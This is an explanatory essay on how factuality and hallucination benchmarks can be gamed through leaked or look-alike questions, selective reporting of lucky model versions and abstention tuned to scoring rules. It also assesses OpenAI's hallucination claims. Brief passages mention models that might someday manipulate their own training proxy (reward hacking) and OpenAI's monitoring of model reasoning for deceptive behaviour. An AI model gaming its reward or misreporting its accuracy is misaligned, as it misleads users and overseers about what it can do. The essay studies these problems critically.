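The developers of the medical system MDIA shortened its replies to suit HealthBench and probably made them more useful, while the Texarkana contractors raised test scores by teaching the answers. A developer's announcement of fewer hallucinations on a well-known test doesn't show by itself whether the gain is more like MDIA's or Texarkana's.

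### Four variants of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants in 2018. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) lists them as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart arises because a proxy never matches the goal exactly, so picking the highest score also selects for whatever else raises scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on theoretical problems in AI, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players tend to be better, but the tallest is seldom the best. Luck can also raise a model's score on a factuality test. If luck moves scores about as much as real differences between models do, only half of a leading model's margin over the mean is real on average, so a model that beats the mean by 6 points should beat it by about 3 on a new test. This variant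 is the easiest to correct, because anyone who knows how noisy a test is can discount the top scores.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated over the usual range but not at extreme values. A model that gives somewhat fewer wrong answers is usually more useful. But when Mohamadi and colleagues raised the penalty for wrong answers to 20, one model abstained on every puzzle, so it made no errors but was useless. Results in the usual range do little to predict such failures.

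Causal Goodhart occurs when a third factor causes both the proxy and the goal, so changing the proxy does not change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies training a model against an imperfect automatic judge, uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so the judge may learn to prefer length, and the model then learns to write longer answers that are no better. Citations could work the same way. Careful writers cite their sources and get their facts right, but a model does not learn any facts by learning to put a citation after every sentence.

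In adversarial Goodhart, someone manipulates the proxy, as the Texarkana contractors did. A developer would do the same by adding a test's questions and answers to a model's training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the term for manipulation by the model itself. The models it tested were too weak to do this, but it warns that later models might be able to.

Some of these variants do more damage than others. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak, and a higher score still tends to mean a better model. If huge discrepancies are common enough relative to the spread of the goal, the relationship reverses at the top, where higher values of *M* go with lower values of *G*.

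Suppose 100 models have true accuracies between 40% and 60%, and luck moves each score by a point or two. The models at the top of the ranking will all be among the most accurate. Now suppose three of the models, each with a true accuracy of 45%, have trained on the test and gained 30 points. They take the first three places with scores of about 75%, and a buyer who chooses the winner gets a below-average model. The ranking of the other 97 models is as informative as before.

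### Leaked questions and look-alike questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose a model that never abstains knows the answers to 40% of a test's 1,000 questions. If 200 of the questions leak into its training data and it learns all 200 answers, it gains the 120 it did not already know, and its accuracy rises to 52%. Its share of wrong answers falls by a fifth, from 60% to 48%, but only users who ask one of those 120 questions will notice a difference. Contamination can be accidental, because many tests are on public websites and developers collect web pages in bulk.

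A developer can get a similar gain without any leak by training on questions that resemble the test. SimpleQA makes this easy because it repeats similar questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a revision of the test by Google researchers, reports that 119 of the original questions ask when Colombian municipalities were founded. They make up 2.7% of the test, so a model that learned a table of these dates could gain up to 2.7 points, though few users would benefit.

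The clearest experiment on look-alike training comes from outside factuality. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer, and the site ranks models by these votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, trained versions of one model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. When that share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the Arena data brought only limited benefits on other tasks.

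### Tuning abstention to the scoring rule

A developer can also adjust how readily a model guesses. SimpleQA's headline number is the F-score, the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one over all questions and the other over attempted questions. For a test of *N* questions with *c* right answers and *i* wrong ones, it works out as

F = 2*c* / (*N* + *c* + *i*)

An extra guess with probability *p* of being right adds 2*p* on average to the numerator of the F-score and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever *p* is more than half of the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess that has more than a 20% chance of being right. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the OpenAI paper that introduced SimpleQA. They thank Adam Kalai for pointing this out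 and suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers as an alternative.

Models with nearly equal F-scores can therefore hallucinate at very different rates. Haas and colleagues reported F-scores of 28.3 for Claude Opus 4 and 28.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4 gave about 16 wrong answers per 100 questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave about 69.

If a developer wants a lower hallucination rate instead, it can train the model to abstain on short trivia questions. Whether this helps users depends on whether the model also becomes more careful when it writes at length. Fan and colleagues found that models abstain much less in open-ended replies. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) used 600 queries to ask 16 models the same factual questions alone and as part of longer requests, and the answers often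 disagreed. A model might give Einstein's birth date correctly when asked directly, then get it wrong in an account of his life. Accuracy also depended on a fact's position in the reply, and right or wrong answers tended to come in runs.

### The luckiest of twenty versions

Developers usually have several candidate versions of a model before a release. If they publish the score of the best one, they publish some luck with it. Suppose 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 50%, and each takes a test of 1,000 questions. The standard deviation of each score is

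√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 1.58 percentage points

The best of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The top version should therefore score about 53%, 3 points above the average, even though it is no better than the others.

| Equal versions tested | Expected gain of the best, 1,000 questions | Expected gain of the best, 4,326 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |
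| 10 | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 3.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 1.9 points |

A longer test reduces the effect, and each additional version tested adds less to it than the last. The calculation assumes that each version's luck is independent, but versions of one model tend to know the same facts, so their scores are correlated and the gain is smaller. At a correlation of 0.75, the gain from 20 versions halves to 1.5 points.

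The same luck that produces a three-point difference matters far more when errors are rare. Suppose each of the 20 versions gets 2% of its claims wrong, and the developer checks 1,000 claims from each. A typical version will have about 20 wrong claims, but the luckiest will have about 12. If the previous model also had a true error rate of 2%, the developer could announce a 40% fall in hallucinations even though the true rate hasn't changed.

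There is good evidence that developers select versions this way. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. They identified 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

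Running more private versions also gives a developer more of the Arena's prompts, which can help it train on prompts that resemble the test's. When Singh and colleagues ran three versions of their own instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

The Leaderboard Illusion does not show how much Meta or Google gained from testing private versions on Chatbot Arena, because the scores of those versions were unavailable. To estimate the effect, its researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. The difference is within the margin of error, so chance alone was enough to move a model past four competitors. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

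The estimates from simulation are less reliable, because the paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed users their model less often than rival models. That is a reason to read their recommendations with some care, but it doesn't affect the experiment with identical copies.

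Picking the best-scoring version of a model is even easier on a factuality test such as SimpleQA, because the questions and grading code are public. A developer can test a hundred versions without asking anyone, and outsiders would see only the final score. Developers can also choose which tests to mention. Reiter (2025), a critic of leaderboards, observes that the few he respects are often missing from announcements of new models.

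### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was one of the first widely used tests of whether language models tell the truth. Its 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, are all meant to lead a model into repeating a popular misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 replied that you would have seven years of bad luck.

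Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote the questions in TruthfulQA with GPT-3 in mind. They tested 437 of them on GPT-3, having dropped any that it answered correctly every time. They wrote the other 380 from that experience, without testing them. The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, against 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family, apparently because they had learned common misconceptions better.

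Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful, so a model that always abstained would have scored 100%. They therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. The best model did much worse by that standard, with only 21% of its answers both true and informative.

In the original TruthfulQA test, people judged the replies, which was slow, and many later papers used a multiple-choice version instead. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), a post by the AI researcher Alex Turner, shows that a test-taker could often find the right option in that version without seeing the question. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and two of the four options are smoking weed and smoking marijuana. These mean the same thing and only one option can be right, so both must be wrong. In other questions, the right option is the one least like the rest.

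Turner examined 256 questions and found only 37 that resisted both tricks. Random guessing would score 22.4%, while always choosing the odd one out would score 73%, more than GPT-4's 60% at release. Combining the two tricks could in theory score 79.6%, though Turner notes that this may be slightly too high because someone pointed out a flaw in his reasoning. When he had a Gemini model apply the tricks without seeing the questions, it scored 66.6%.

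This does not show that models had been using the tricks. TurnTrout reports that TruthfulQA's creators concluded that models probably weren't, at least when shown no solved examples. The creators also published a version with only two options per question, and models' scores on it closely matched those on the old one. Later research showed that the new version can be gamed too.

TruthfulQA had meanwhile leaked into training data. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran a ranking of freely available models called the Open LLM Leaderboard. In Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, Fourrier, Habib and colleagues explain why they replaced all the leaderboard's tests. One reason was that some collections of training examples included TruthfulQA and the math test GSM8K, so some scores no longer reflected general performance.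 In a complaint on the company's site, *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, a user named two such collections and said that many high-scoring small models had trained on them or were merged from models that had. Merging can therefore spread contamination to models whose makers never trained on the test themselves. The user did not estimate how many points the affected models gained.

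In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether tests meant to measure safety measure anything other than general ability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of reasoning and knowledge into one capability score per model, then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on the safety tests. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scores had a correlation of 81.2% with capability and 83.1% with the computing used in training. For comparison, students' scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college-entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%.

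A developer could thus train a bigger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and present this as progress on honesty. The correlation held, at 69.7%, even for models that had only been pretrained, the opposite of what Lin and colleagues found in 2021. But not every such test correlates this strongly with accuracy. The correlation for one measure of calibration error was only 20.1%.

A user who wants fewer false answers may not care whether the improvement comes from honesty training or a bigger model. The correlation also fits a more favorable explanation. If all developers trained their models equally well to reject popular myths, most of the remaining differences in score would come from knowledge. The finding is a good reason not to treat TruthfulQA as a separate measure of honesty, but it is no reason to think higher scores were fake.

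By September 2025, Haas and colleagues had listed TruthfulQA among the saturated tests, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. Turner advises against using the original multiple-choice version. The test still has historical value, but a buyer can learn very little about a current model from a high score on it.

### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024 because models already scored near the maximum on older quizzes such as TriviaQA. It has 4,326 short questions, like who received a certain engineering award in 2010. Wei and colleagues had people write the questions and check the replies of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. A question went forward only if at least one reply was wrong. A second person then answered it independently, and the question stayed in the test only if the two answers matched.

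The filter worked on other developers' models too. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%.

To check the reference answers, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. In 15 cases the grader was at fault, and in 13 the third person had made a mistake or left something out. The other 28 were due to problems with the questions, so the researchers estimate that about 3% of the test is faulty. In one case, reputable sources disagreed about when Richard Nixon retired from the Navy.

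A 3% error rate in SimpleQA's answers hardly matters when the best model gets 43% right, but it matters a lot near the top of the scale. A model that knew everything would score about 97%, so two models at 95% and 97% might differ only in how often they agree with faulty answers. Models reach that range when they can search. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores on their revised version when models can use tools, and say it should be used only to measure what a model knows without them. SimpleQA scores with search are therefore close to useless for comparing leading models, and a high score does not show that the model can look up a difficult legal or medical point.

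Haas and colleagues revised the test because of its repeated topics and wrong answers, which made it hard to tell real gains from overfitting, when a model learns a test's quirks instead of the ability. They published the score of one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, after each step:

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Remove questions with the same source or similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
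| Remove questions whose sources restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance subjects and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve or remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range of values for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Keep the 1,000 hardest | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Accepting numerical answers that were slightly off raised the same model's score by 1.9 points, and dropping the easiest questions lowered it by 2.8. Differences of this size between two models' published scores can therefore come from the version of the test or the grading instructions.

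In the last step, the researchers dropped questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered correctly. They wanted to leave developers "headroom to hill-climb", so they expected people to aim at the test. When removing duplicates and balancing subjects, they also favored questions that these three models had missed. Choosing questions this way tends to lower the scores of the models used for filtering and of their close relatives. Scores on the new version were lower than on the old by 3.5 points for GPT-4o, 4.0 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, while OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on both versions, but its lead over GPT-5 narrowed from 4.6 points to 3.3.

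In September 2025, the best F-score on the revised test without search was 55.6, which left plenty of room for improvement. Later tests still filter questions for difficulty. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a set of questions based on what many users have shown an interest in, but the builders kept only those that were still challenging for models. Such filtering delays saturation, but it also moves the test away from the questions users usually ask.

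### Vectara's summarization leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, has ranked models since 2023 by how often they add unsupported material when they summarize an article. The leaderboard therefore measures groundedness. It relies on the company's own detection model, HHEM, according to Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Vectara.

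The original set had 1,000 articles, many from existing research datasets, so some may have been in the models' training data. The set is also too small to reliably rank models that rarely make mistakes. If two models have true hallucination rates of 1% and 1.5%, they will average 10 and 15 faulty summaries, and chance will often reverse their order.

Nearly two years after the launch, the company replaced the data. In *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*, Awadallah and Mendelevitch describe a new set of more than 7,700 articles, which mixes simple and complex texts and tests whether models stay consistent with longer ones. They present it as a harder test that better reflects current models and the industries that use them. The larger set also removes much of the effect of luck. On 7,700 articles, the two models would average 77 and about 116 faulty summaries,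 and luck would rarely reverse their order.

Hallucination rates from the old and new leaderboards are not comparable. If a model's rate goes up, the only reason may be that the new leaderboard uses harder articles.

Developers can still aim at the test even when its articles are new. Godbole and Jia found that automatic metrics are biased against paraphrase, so a developer could lower its model's hallucination rate by training it to copy more, without improving its understanding of what it reads. Vectara's account contains no evidence that anyone has done this.

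### Telling real improvement from a better score

Training a model to do well on a test of obscure factual questions can improve it, because the model may learn facts or learn to admit ignorance. Wei and colleagues released SimpleQA partly to encourage this.

There is some evidence that gains on these tests were real. Models' TruthfulQA scores closely followed their results on 12 other tests, which would not have happened if they had done well mainly by memorizing TruthfulQA. On SimpleQA without search, the best model in 2025 had an F-score of about 55, while a model that had learned all the published answers would have scored about 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score also fell by less than a point when Haas and colleagues removed the repetitive questions, which suggests that it had gained little from the repetition. This evidence is weaker, because the remaining questions were public too.

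Checking whether a gain carries over to unseen tests of the same ability is a better way to tell real improvement from gains limited to one test. Suppose a developer's old model gets 60% of the questions on a public test wrong, and each of three possible new models gets 40% wrong. All four models then take two more tests, one with newly written questions of the same kind and one that asks for similar facts in long answers.

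| Share of facts wrong | Old model | New model A | New model B | New model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public test | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| New questions of the same kind | 60% | 41% | 58% | 41% |
| Similar facts in long answers | 30% | 21% | 30% | 30% |

All three models have the same public score. Model A has probably learned more or become more careful in general. Model B's gain nearly disappears on new questions, so it has probably seen the public ones or scored well by chance. Model C has improved at short questions, perhaps by abstaining more, but its biographies will contain as many false statements as before. Singh and colleagues' model resembles C, since its large gain on Arena-style prompts hardly carried over to other tasks.

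The new test needs enough questions to distinguish real differences from chance. With 1,000 questions and error rates near 50%, chance alone gives the gap between two models a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Model B's 2-point gain on new questions could easily be due to chance, but the 19-point gains of A and C are too large for that. If error rates are around 1%, as they are on some long-answer tests, 1,000 claims are far too few to confirm that a rate has halved.

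The new test also has to measure the same ability as the first. A model that has learned to reject popular myths should do better on myths it hasn't seen, but it wouldn't be expected to know more Colombian founding dates. A lack of improvement on those dates wouldn't show that the developer gamed the first test. Even a gain that carries over from one set of trivia questions to another is weak evidence that a product will answer users' questions about court rulings more accurately.

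An unseen test stops being unseen once developers use it to choose between models. If a developer runs 20 versions of a model on it and releases the one with the best score, that score again includes about 3 points of luck, and the developer needs another new set of questions to find out how much of the gain is real.

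## Reading a model developer's claim of fewer hallucinations

Developers test new models on private questions before release, and the figures in their announcements often come from these tests. Private questions leak less easily than public ones, but outsiders can't check the results. OpenAI has claimed fewer hallucinations for most of its models since GPT-5, and its system cards give enough detail to show how it reached those claims.

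### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.3

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two new models with their predecessors. gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o as the fast model that answers most questions, and gpt-5-thinking replaced o3 as the model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI tested all four on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing enabled, and on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, with browsing disabled.

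| Measure | gpt-5-main compared with GPT-4o | gpt-5-thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims with a minor or major error, ChatGPT-style prompts | 26% lower | 65% lower |
| Replies with at least one major error, same prompts | 44% fewer | 78% fewer |
| Wrong answers on SimpleQA | 10% fewer | 13% fewer |

A journalist could truthfully write that gpt-5-thinking hallucinated 13% less than its predecessor, o3, or 78% less. The 13% figure comes from SimpleQA, where the share of wrong answers fell from 46% to 40%, which OpenAI itself calls a slight improvement. The 78% figure comes from a test in which the model could look things up, so some of the gain may come from better searching. But gpt-5-thinking also made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 in long answers to public prompts, with or without browsing, so better searching doesn't explain all of the improvement.

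The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of test. Lyubimova reports in Aigazine that GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated 30 to 40% less than GPT-5.1 Thinking. According to the same article, GPT-5.1 Thinking had been worse than GPT-5 Thinking, which got 1.1% of its claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of its replies. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rates of 0.8% and 5.8% are 27% and 21% lower than GPT-5 Thinking's, so part of the advertised improvement only made up for GPT-5.1 Thinking's regression.

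OpenAI's next widely quoted figure was 26.8% fewer hallucinations for GPT-5.3 Instant. The Instant models answer ChatGPT users quickly, without long reasoning.

### The 2026 claims and their prompt sets

From GPT-5.5 onward, OpenAI's cards draw on up to three collections of prompts, which OpenAI describes in the card for GPT-5.5 Instant:

- The "factuality heavy" set, which OpenAI calls its primary one, contains prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts.
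- The "user flagged failures" are conversations, with identifying details removed, in which users of earlier models reported a factual error.
- The "high stakes" set contains difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

A grading model with web access checks each reply, and OpenAI reports both claim-level and response-level error rates. The response-level rate counted only major errors in the GPT-5 card but counts any factual error in the newer description, so the 2025 and 2026 response-level rates are not comparable.

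| Model and date | Compared with | OpenAI's claim | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% more likely to be correct, 3% fewer replies with an error | Flagged |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.3 Instant | 52.5% fewer false claims | High stakes |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims | Flagged |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-5.5 | "Slightly fewer" errors | Flagged |
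| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates roughly 60% lower | All three |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates over 60% lower | High stakes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates roughly 30% lower | The other two |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | GPT-5.6 Sol | "Substantially fewer" errors | Flagged |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | "Substantially fewer" errors | Flagged |

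Only the flagged conversations appear in all of these cards. OpenAI reported the other two sets only for the models that became ChatGPT's everyday defaults, so a reader cannot track results on them from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-6.

The headlines also used numbers from the sets with the most impressive results. The Verge (2026) quotes OpenAI's figures of 52.5% for high-stakes prompts and 37.3% for flagged conversations, and SiliconANGLE (2026) repeats the 37.3%. Neither figure comes from the primary set. OpenAI writes in the card that the improvement was strongest in high-stakes domains, so it was presumably smaller than 52.5% on ordinary factual prompts.

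In August, The Decoder reported that replies with at least one error had fallen by 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62% for GPT-5.6 Luna on finance, medicine and law prompts, and added that nobody had independently verified the figures. In OpenAI's system card for the release, *GPT-5.6* (2026), Luna's improvement on the other two prompt sets is about half as large, roughly 30%. Luna became the default model for free ChatGPT users, most of whom don't ask difficult legal questions. If one prompt in ten were high-stakes, and high-stakes and other prompts started with the same error rate, the overall fall for a free user would be about 33% (a tenth of 62 plus nine-tenths of 30).

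The size of the improvement in GPT-5.6 Sol also depends on the version. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) claimed only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, a reasoning model. The improvement of roughly 60% was for a version that OpenAI released a month later for everyday chat and compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, a weaker baseline. According to OpenAI's announcement, that version is available only in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Companies that used GPT-5.6 Sol through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, or through ChatGPT Work still had the July version, so the 60% claim did not apply to them.

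### What "production prevalence" leaves open

OpenAI attached the same caveat, word for word, to the three prompt sets in May and August. It chose the prompts to show where a model is most likely to hallucinate, and the resulting values "do not reflect production prevalence", meaning the error rate in real conversations with ChatGPT users. People seldom include this caveat when they quote the percentages.

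The caveat is about the level of the error rate, but the percentage cut may not hold in everyday conversations either. In Luna's results, the cut is twice as large on one set as on another. None of the three sets represents everyday conversations as a whole, so there is no reason to expect the cut there to match any of them. It could be smaller, because everyday questions leave less to fix, or larger, if most everyday errors are easy ones that a better model no longer makes.

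A test built from flagged conversations is also biased against the model that produced them. Suppose an old model and a new one answer the same 1,000 questions. Each gets 100 wrong, and 40 of those questions are the same for both. On a test made of the old model's 100 failures, the old model gets all 100 wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong. Errors appear to fall by 60%, although the two models are equally accurate on the full set, because the test leaves out the 60 questions that only the new model gets wrong.

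The real effect is milder because the conversations come from users of several earlier models, people don't flag every error, and a model that errs once may answer correctly on a second attempt. Selection alone also would not produce some of OpenAI's results. GPT-5.5 Instant improved less on flagged conversations than on high-stakes prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol's August version improved about as much on the primary set as on the flagged one. Still, the published claim for the three GPT-6 models is based only on flagged conversations, and nothing in the cards offsets the bias for them.

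In July OpenAI added a measure that needs the same caution. Besides counting replies with any error, it now checks whether the model repeats the specific error the user had flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol did this significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall, so it may have replaced many old mistakes with new ones. For example, if the old model repeats the flagged mistake in 40 of 100 conversations and makes some mistake in 70, and the new one repeats it in 20 but still makes some mistake in 67, the rate of repeated mistakes has halved while the rate of replies with any mistake has barely changed. The second rate is more relevant to a user who wants a reply without errors.

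### How the starting rate disappears

A relative cut alone doesn't show how many errors remain. OpenAI claimed that, on high-stakes prompts, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false statements, and later that GPT-5.6 Sol had error rates roughly 60% lower. If both cuts apply to the same measure, the second takes about 60% off the 47.5% that the first left. That leaves about 0.475 × 0.4 = 0.19 of the original rate, a total fall of about 81%.

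An 81% fall can leave a model very safe or rather dangerous, depending on its starting point. The table shows three possible starting points for GPT-5.3 Instant. The last column is the average number of false claims in a reply that makes twenty claims.

| False claims per 1,000, GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | False claims in a twenty-claim reply by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
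| 200 | 95 | 38 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 24 | 10 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.04 |

In the first row, a lawyer should expect a false statement in about half of long replies or more. In the last row, about one such reply in 25 would contain one. OpenAI's cards show the actual rates only as bars in a chart, while the text and the announcements give only the percentage reduction. To find out which row applies, a reader has to measure the bars.

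The reductions reported in May and August may not combine into one overall figure. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and again in June, and other parts of the August card list the versions separately. If the updates changed how often the model hallucinated, the August comparison may start from a different rate than the May comparison ended at. The 52.5% also counts claims, while the roughly 60% covers "factual error rates", which could mean errors per claim or per reply.

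The grader's mistakes can make the measured hallucination rate too high or too low. In 2025, OpenAI had people independently check claims that its grader had judged, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. After reviewing the disagreements by hand, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch errors that the people had missed. This may well be true, since a model that searches the web for every claim can check more thoroughly than a person. But the 75% agreement rate doesn't separate errors the grader missed from correct claims it flagged.

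If the number of mistaken flags stayed the same, the drop in flags would understate OpenAI's progress. Suppose that 20 of every 100 flags on GPT-5.3 Instant's claims were mistaken, and that GPT-5.5 Instant drew the same number of mistaken flags. Total flags fell from 100 to 47.5, a drop of 52.5%, but real errors would have fallen from 80 to 27.5, a drop of 66%. If the new model's phrasing drew fewer flags, the drop would instead overstate the progress.

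### More claims in each reply

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per reply.

The share of correct claims can have risen by 23% only if at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct. If 90% had been correct, a 23% increase would take the new model past 100%. A share of 81% or lower is conceivable on conversations chosen for their errors, but OpenAI more likely means that the share of false claims fell by 23%.

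On that reading, if errors are independent, a 23% lower error rate per claim and a 3% lower chance that a reply contains any error together imply about 25% more claims per reply. The average reply then contains 0.77 × 1.25 = 0.96 times as many false claims as before. Users who read the whole reply saw nearly as many false claims as before, along with more true ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether they wanted the extra facts.

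OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the 3% figure alongside the 23% and explaining why they differ. From the 23% alone, readers could not have known that the chance of an error-free reply had hardly changed.

### GPT-5.5 and the 86% figure

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis reported an 86% hallucination rate for GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience. This figure is mostly compatible with OpenAI's claims of fewer errors, but it appears to contradict them, and people could easily use it to argue that developers' figures are worthless.

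The 52.5% describes GPT-5.5 Instant, a different model, so it doesn't belong in the comparison. The 86% should be compared with the 23% and the 3%, but those are changes and the 86% is a level. A model can improve a great deal and still have a high error rate.

Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate for GPT-5.5 looks high in large part because it leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly. If GPT-5.5 got half of the questions right, it gave false answers to 43% of all questions. If it got 60% right, the figure is 34%. AA-Omniscience also asks hard quiz questions without search, while most claims in a long reply are easier.

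The SimpleQA results in OpenAI's GPT-5 card provide a better test of whether the two organizations disagree, because readers can use them to calculate the same kind of rate that Artificial Analysis uses.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 93% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 87% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 89% |

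In August 2025, OpenAI published data showing that its leading models made up an answer about nine times in ten when they didn't have one. The 86% for GPT-5.5 comes from a later model and different questions, but it measures the same behavior. Artificial Analysis and OpenAI reported compatible results using different definitions.

Differences in task and arithmetic cannot explain why GPT-5.5 had a much higher hallucination rate than other models that took the same test and were scored with the same denominator. On the original version of AA-Omniscience, the rate was 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 64% for Grok 4. The remaining explanation is that GPT-5.5 guesses more readily when it doesn't know the answer. This habit would not show up in either of OpenAI's April figures, because a model that knows more will make fewer false claims even if it is just as ready to guess when it doesn't know.

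How much this matters depends on the product. ChatGPT searches the web by default, and a search often supplies the missing fact. But OpenAI noted in 2025 that many requests to its models through the API, which lets other companies build on them, use no browsing tools. A company whose product answers questions as obscure as those on AA-Omniscience without browsing should give more weight to the 86% than to the 23%.

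### A production estimate in another chapter

OpenAI has a method called deployment simulation that comes close to measuring the deployed error rate, and uses it for other kinds of bad behavior. Before releasing a model, OpenAI takes a roughly representative sample of past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model write a new final reply to each, and has a grader label the results. In July, it used this method to forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy.

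To check the method, OpenAI rewrote GPT-5.5's replies with GPT-5.5 itself and compared the simulated rates with the real ones. The median simulated rate was off by a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deceptive and other misaligned behavior.

One category in that second group is "fabricated facts". In the April card, OpenAI reported that the simulation suggested GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4. It suspected a measurement flaw, because the software that removes personal details from conversations may cause false alarms, possibly at different rates for the two models. The July card does not list fabricated facts among the significant changes, but it mentions the category when explaining why OpenAI doesn't consider the increases especially risky. OpenAI writes that the rate is very low and that the grader for this category is known to be imprecise.

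This category is probably much narrower than hallucination. OpenAI looks for misaligned behavior by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so an honest mistake might not count. OpenAI itself also says the estimates are uncertain. Even so, a reader who looked only at the hallucination section would have seen a 23% improvement and missed the one measurement on representative conversations, which showed worse results.

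The same method could in principle measure how often a deployed model hallucinates. The main obstacle is that the grader's false alarms could outnumber the real errors in ordinary use. Hard prompts avoid this problem, which is a legitimate reason for OpenAI to prefer them as what it calls "a sensitive research signal".

### When a developer reports that things got worse

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reported that both models hallucinated more than the older reasoning model, o1, on PersonQA, the company's own set of questions about public figures. The hallucination rate was 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less. It observed that o3 made more claims overall, and so more right and more wrong ones, and wrote that it needed more research to understand why.

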